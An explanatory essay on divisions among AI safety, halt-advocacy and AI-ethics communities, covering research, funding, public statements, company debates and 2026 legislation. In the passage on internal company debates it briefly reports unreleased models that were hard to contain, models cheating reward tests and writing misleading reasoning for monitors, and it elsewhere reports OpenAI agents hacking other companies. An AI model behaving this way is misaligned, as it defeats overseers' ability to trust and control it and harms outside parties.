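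By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and supported only a small amount of alignment research. It still does research on how to enforce a halt. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the off switch and halt that MIRI favours with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), its governance team had six new papers ready that summer for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

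### What each group tries to find out

MIRI asks, among other questions, how engineers could make AI chips report what they are doing in a way their owners can't falsify. MIRI (2025) told donors that it wanted to work out the next technical steps and the laws that would require them. Such chips, if they are possible, would let rival governments agree to a halt and still run their data centres for harmless work. Otherwise, inspectors would have to keep many chips switched off, and every government would give up more by signing.

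Safeguard builders mostly study models that already exist, using interpretability, evaluations and alignment training. It matters to all three whether a researcher can tell, from a model's internal activity, that it is behaving well only because it suspects a test. If researchers could tell reliably, developers could set aside the test results affected by such suspicion and have more confidence in the rest. Otherwise, a good score would be a much weaker reason to release a model, and the case for delay would be stronger.

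Present-harms critics ask questions about particular systems and the people they affect, such as whether a program that picks patients for extra care overlooks Black patients who are as ill as the white patients it picks. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found this kind of bias in a health program already in use. An audit like that can lead a hospital to change the program, and it gives patients and regulators evidence against whoever built or bought it. Documentation helps too, because a developer who has stated what a system is for can't easily deny responsibility when it fails at that task.

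These questions require different evidence. Silva, who argues that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The models identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics from their titles and abstracts. A paper could use more than one kind of method or evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
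|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers hardly ever study people or audit systems in use. Ethics researchers do so about ten times as often, but even their papers include few audits, considering how much critics who focus on present harms rely on them.

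The fields can miss each other's findings. Silva lists papers showing that filters and training meant to make language models less toxic can harm speakers of African American English. These papers present this as an ethical problem, so an engineer who reads only safety research might never learn that safety measures can cause this harm.

### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of their safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. They then built a co-author network of the 4,564 people with more than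 one paper.

In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors worked in the same field. The share was 73.5% among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. The overall share is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts in each field's figure but only once in the total. The percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations within safety, there were about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have been within one field.

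In the network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields, yet the three percentages fit together as if every author belonged to only one. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each to one field, and both choices would make the division look sharper than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the fields are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of this concentration has little to do with the two fields. Their measure of distance is better evidence, and it shows a real but modest gap. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

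Co-authorship can't show who reads whose work, and the study leaves out preprints, company reports and online forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, covers some of what happens outside conferences. It identifies four areas in which people worried about catastrophic AI risk build a community and produce its knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, picks a career with the community's help and ends up building language models at a technology company. The same community has shaped both the student's idea of the problem and the choice of job.

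Training newcomers to care about the community's own questions could lead its members to share a mistake, but every academic field does this, so it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Members also lose some outside criticism when they publish on forums. A commenter on Bourgon's announcement complained that forum readers often can't tell truth from convincing nonsense, while another replied that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than placing an article in the media. Both have a point, and the case for speed is stronger when models change every few months.

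### How much safety research is about extinction

The fields look less opposed in their daily work than in their public arguments. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a slightly corrupted image that a program misclassifies. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, and only some papers in it discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work that made aircraft and medicines safer, and they worry that treating it as a project about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

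The search method partly produced this result. It selected papers containing words that began with "robust", so it was bound to find many about robustness, and it left out the forums where people discuss extinction most. The search also ended in November 2023, before the field's fastest growth.

Silva used a much narrower definition that excludes the ordinary reliability of everyday systems, and still found little research directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, compared with 761 about interpretability. Silva finds this surprising in a field that justifies itself by the threat of catastrophe. Safeguard builders can answer that they hope to use interpretability, among other methods, to catch deceptive models, and that AI companies publish much of the more direct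 work. Still, researchers can do most of the work these conferences publish as safety research without having any view on extinction.

The same data don't show safety crowding out ethics, as some complain it does, though ethics might have grown faster without it. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. But ethics kept a share of between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Silva has a stronger complaint about what safety leaves out, since only eight of the safety papers mention race in their abstracts. That is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics, and some safety papers may discuss race only in the body.

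### Who pays for the work

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 11 organisations that fund AI safety. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
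| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Six smaller funders together | About $29 million | At least $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Its own account, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million, not $400 million, for 2025. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and it wants the field ready for a wave of new donors.

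Most of the large grants the funder describes support technical or empirical work. Its largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three.

Halt advocates have much smaller budgets. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so the grant to Resolution would fund MIRI for twenty years. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI sought $6 million and received about $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. The match came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. His priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, as well as more conventional safety work.

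The *Bulletin* doesn't cover funders of research on present harms. Ten foundations made the best-known commitment to that work in November 2023, when they promised more than $200 million. Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026 alone.

Philanthropy provides only part of the money for AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook it around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up institutes or programmes. It also finds that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Coefficient's AI budget has grown about sixfold since 2024, so governments may no longer be ahead. AI companies also pay their own safety teams, so any one donor's share is smaller than it appears in the table.

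The 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, they wanted slightly less work on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of the answers from those who expected AGI after 2032.

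The leaders who gave these answers may still consider alignment important. The questions were about changes to current spending, so someone might leave out technical research because it already receives so much. One critic pointed out that some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. Many leaders also thought the field lacked talented people more than money. If so, a large grant for advocacy might achieve little until someone finds the staff.

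### Whether the money narrows what people say

A dominant funder could narrow a field by choosing people who already agree with it, or by making researchers afraid to publish something that might lose them their next grant. Both are possible because few people make the funding decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that a new member of its AI staff would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. This lets Coefficient act quickly, as when it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, but two people's blind spots can also determine what a large sum pays for.

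There is less evidence that researchers change what they say. MIRI told donors it didn't know how many of its past funders would support its new work, and it fell well short of its fundraising target. Some donors may dislike paying people to raise the alarm, but others may doubt that MIRI's plan will work, and a funder who turns it down for that reason isn't silencing anyone.

Silva argues that AI companies' safety frameworks determine which tests researchers build and therefore which work they can get funded and published. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. The argument is plausible, but Silva counted papers, not grants, and can't show that the frameworks caused the pattern in those papers.

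*A Genealogy of AI Safety* offers some evidence against the idea that donors set the agenda. By its count, interpretability has received only about $1 million in grants, but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Donors clearly didn't create this interest. The most likely explanation is that AI companies employ many of the researchers, who would then depend on the companies whose models they study rather than on donors.

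Defenders of the current arrangement can point to Redwood as a case where a large funder rewarded scrutiny of a leading company. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, and Coefficient cited that work when it announced the grant of more than $70 million. But Coefficient's money comes mainly from Moskovitz, not from OpenAI.

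More of the money may soon come from the companies themselves. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion. Much of this will probably go to causes such as global health, but even a small fraction would exceed everything in the table. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

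That would give safety researchers a financial stake in the success of AI companies. A successful halt or a crash would probably destroy much of the value of the shares that fund their work. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of their wealth in AI. One commenter on a draft thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less valuable if AI had stalled. That reasoning doesn't apply to a halt achieved by treaty, because governments would need researchers to monitor it just as the money ran out.

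Tallinn already funds people who want to restrict AI, so a donor with money in the industry won't necessarily avoid them. It is harder to predict whether the companies' own foundations will do the same. One useful test would be to compare what the OpenAI Foundation's grantees publish about OpenAI with what similar researchers publish without its money. Another would be to see whether the foundation ever pays for work on how to make OpenAI stop.

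## How the division shapes public campaigns and law

Someone organising a public statement needs people with different strategies to sign the same text, and the easiest way to get them to sign is to leave out whatever they disagree about. Campaigners have published four prominent statements on AI since 2023: an open letter in March 2023, a one-sentence statement in May 2023, a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. People who agreed about one statement often disagreed about the next.

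### What each statement asked for

| Date and organiser | Request | Some of the people who signed | On the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Marcus, Musk | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Yudkowsky; the critics who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Altman, Amodei | Present-harms critics, such as researchers at DAIR |
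| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark, Bannon | The heads of the leading American AI companies |
| November 2026, Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good | Soares, Torres, Pinker, the founder of e/acc | Anthropic |

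An open letter in March 2023 called for a brief pause in training the largest models. Those who refused to sign had different reasons. Altman said the letter missed most of the technical detail about where to pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he hadn't signed because the letter understated the danger and its proposal didn't go far enough, while the "Stochastic Parrots" group thought it focused on the wrong danger. Signing didn't guarantee restraint either, since Musk, who signed, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

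The sentence published in May included no specific proposal, so Altman and Amodei could sign it alongside people who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, although they say in their book that they considered it a severe understatement. People were now divided over the extinction framing, which put advocates of a halt on the same side as the companies. The sentence helped make the fear respectable, but it gave legislators who agreed with it no policy to pursue.

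The October 2025 statement did propose something a legislature could enact. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon both signed it, so party politics doesn't explain who was on which side. The company heads who had signed in 2023 were now on the opposite side from those calling for a halt.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wanted the 2025 statement to expose a division that the 2023 sentence had hidden. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable, and wants their own company or country to build it first, can agree that preventing extinction deserves priority but can hardly agree to a ban. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* he says that the "race safely" camp mostly supports voluntary commitments, while the other camp tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. He expects such standards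 to allow powerful AI tools that people can control, but to block superintelligence until its developers can meet them.

People Tegmark would put in the first camp have good reasons to reject the description. One commenter was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand their position, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. People can hold this position without wanting a race. Karnofsky holds a similar view and would also legally require developers to prove that their systems are safe, which puts him in Tegmark's second camp on policy.

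Other objections were about the wording. A commenter who seems to work at OpenAI pointed out that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how working towards it differs from developing AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another commenter had signed the 2023 sentence and would have accepted a ban until scientists agreed, but objected to requiring public support as well, because majorities have often opposed things that turned out well.

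Tegmark answers that exact definitions can wait. He says lawmakers worked out who counts as a child only after there was broad agreement that child pornography should be illegal. The comparison is weak because people could recognise clear cases of child pornography before it was illegal, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The practical dispute is about which of today's projects are steps towards one.

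A missing signature is also poor evidence of what someone believes. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't been afraid of the effect on his career. Tegmark now invites such people to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues do too. The OpenAI commenter doubted that anyone there would suffer for signing, having heard of no pushback against colleagues who had backed a California safety bill. Some alignment researchers outside the leading companies have also declined to sign a statement they agreed with. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* describes the statement, which supported a ban and was circulated mainly among such researchers.

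Tegmark's supporters reply that the two groups want incompatible things and that calling both "AI safety" obscures this. They have a point, because a minister who consults an AI safety expert needs to know whether that expert wants to stop superintelligence or build it carefully. But this distinction classifies policies better than people. One commenter supports a ban but also works on alignment, thinking the ban will probably fail. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* compares plans rather than camps, and a person can work on more than one plan.

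### A coalition against one company

The division shifted again a year later, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include Soares of MIRI, Miotti of ControlAI and the founder of PauseAI, who all want a halt. Émile Torres, who thinks safety researchers and accelerationists belong to the same movement, also signed, as did the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of AI takeover, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant.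 His signature suggests that even some people who build safeguards don't want that work done at Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

Pinker and Soares could both sign the text because its organisers worded it carefully. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. Because the warning is Anthropic's, Pinker can sign to object to the hypocrisy without having to believe the warning, and Soares can sign to object to the danger.

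Accelerationists who think Anthropic wants too much regulation can also sign the complaint that it has lobbied for "self-serving regulation", as can halt advocates who think it wants too little. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The Center for AI Safety makes almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

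Present-harms critics have a different grievance. Heidy Khlaaf told reporters that Anthropic had focused on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected the harm that current chatbots can do. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as calling the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause a way "to show that they're open for business". *The current AI strategic landscape* points to signs that ethicists and safety advocates are moving closer together. The 2026 statement is consistent with that, but the two groups can agree on an opponent much more easily than on a programme, and the statement doesn't call for a law, a pause or a ban.

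Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while building it, but it has never hidden this. It even told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The statement also accuses the company of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges, which is unfair to the February decision, because Anthropic's chief science officer explained it to *Time*.

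The charge about lobbying has better evidence. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found the wording on that point "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

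Some signatories also have interests of their own. The signatories include founders of other AI companies, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Other developers might conclude from this that making safety promises is riskier than making none.

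Anthropic's fullest answer to its critics that month came from a spokesperson, who told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. The spokesperson did not address the critics' charges individually. Anthropic has succeeded commercially, but the critics mostly dispute that it is still careful. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. His account is second-hand and doesn't show how many researchers disagree, but Anthropic used to count such people among its closest allies.

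### The same argument inside the companies

Six days after the statement appeared, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were having much the same argument. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models.

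The sources gave two technical reasons for their fears. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. The most advanced internal models also show less of their reasoning, and some have written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills can't say what share of the staff they speak for. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. People who are worried also have more reason to call a journalist. Still, the report is consistent with what Hubinger and other senior staff have said under their own names, and neither company denied it.

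Some people at the companies favour a third option, which is to keep the strongest models internal and sell only products based on them. This would stop criminals from using the models directly, but it wouldn't help if a model escaped its developers' control. It would also leave a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, which many signatories of the November statement fear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

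The chief executives had already begun to sound more like their critics. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, in the September post announcing his resignation from Anthropic, wrote that its staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", while OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that by 12 September Amodei and Altman had both called for a slowdown, and that OpenAI was to delay its share sale. Altman later called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

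This was a bigger change for Amodei than signing the July letter, because he was now asking for the slowdown he had called untenable in January. He may have changed his mind about what rivals and governments would accept, or the year's break-ins may have convinced him that the alternative was worse. He and Altman still want limits that apply to everyone, and neither has offered to stop first.

Halt advocates were not satisfied, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. That ban would affect Anthropic's current work, whereas a ban on superintelligence might not affect it for years. After the sale, which raised more than $81 billion, Amodei promised not to speed up training until the company was confident that its models were safe and under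 human control. He also said it would resist pressure from business and politicians, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports. The promise not to speed up is weaker than the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February, and the new shareholders are another source of pressure.

### What lawmakers have taken from each side

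President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. But on 29 September the White House published an accord on safety practices with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the commitments are voluntary, and the accord's title refers to "super intelligence" only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general. Readers who know the term from halt advocates could easily mistake the accord for an agreement about something much more dangerous.

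Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact".

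| Measure | What distinguishes it | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies make voluntary commitments | Self-regulation, which Tegmark associates with the "race safely" camp |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Safeguard builders who would leave most standards to companies |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Safeguard builders who want proof of safety first |
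| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Safeguard builders, with one power that halt advocates could use |
| Manchester Compact, proposed by Burnham | Countries agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Safeguard builders who want international rules |

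All five would let development continue. The MONITOR Act comes closest to Tegmark's comparison with medicines, but requiring approval before release wouldn't restrain a company that kept its best model for its own researchers. Given Mills's report, that looks like a serious gap. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be better placed to notice what such a model was doing.

The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on the speed of AI progress, which the chief executives and the employees who signed the letter have asked for. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, the act's evaluators would by then be examining models that could handle tasks about 32 times as long as today's. The draft has one Republican backer, so it may never take effect.

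The act's liability rules come closer to what present-harms critics want, because they would hold a company responsible for what its product does to other people. But they would cover only a model's unintended actions. If a landlord's screening program rejects Black applicants while working as its developer intended, such a rule might not help them.

Burnham shares some of the halt advocates' concerns. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but he proposed principles and checks, not a prohibition. In December, Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Principles are quicker to agree on than inspections but much easier to break, as the Soviet Union showed by violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

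The rules already in force are narrower. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk far below extinction, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law follows the safeguard builders' approach and their method, since companies such as Anthropic were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

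American politicians have found it easier to agree about present harms when the harm is specific. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2. Legislators could hear from teenagers whose classmates had made such images, and they didn't need a theory of what future systems would do. Bias in hiring or policing is also a present harm, but its victims often can't tell what a program did to them, and the companies that use these programs have reason to resist regulation.

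### Whether warnings of extinction persuade people

Campaigners hope that public fear will make stronger laws possible. Warnings can attract attention, though people also pay attention to warnings they find ridiculous. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. By October a new movement, Team Human, was campaigning for an international agreement to slow AI down.

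Long-running polls are a better guide to whether opinions change. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The first two public statements appeared between those polls, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. In 2025 the figure was 50%, despite two more years of warnings, including a good deal of publicity for halt advocates. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so fear of extinction could have grown without changing the figure.

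Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but participants answered immediately after reading them. Field's short warnings barely changed the opinions of AI experts, who had presumably heard most of it before. Neither study tested a warning like Coxon's, from someone who had given up a job and a stake in the company to make it.

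People can also believe a warning without acting on it. In the survey of registered voters that Jain describes, at most 22% of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their two most important issues. Some of the rest may think politicians can't do anything about it, and others may not fully believe what they told the pollster.

That survey took place in June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies and before Coxon resigned, so the same question might get a different answer now. Asking people to choose between policies would be more useful, since voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by three to one. A campaigner who wants a ban has to persuade people that standards would fail, which a warning about extinction doesn't do by itself.

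Warnings may also have effects that nobody campaigned for. In the August Fortune article, one of Amodei's critics blamed him for the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Residents also have local reasons to object, such as noise and electricity bills, so it is hard to say how much the warnings matter. Halt advocates might be pleased when a town blocks a data centre, but the company can usually build it elsewhere.
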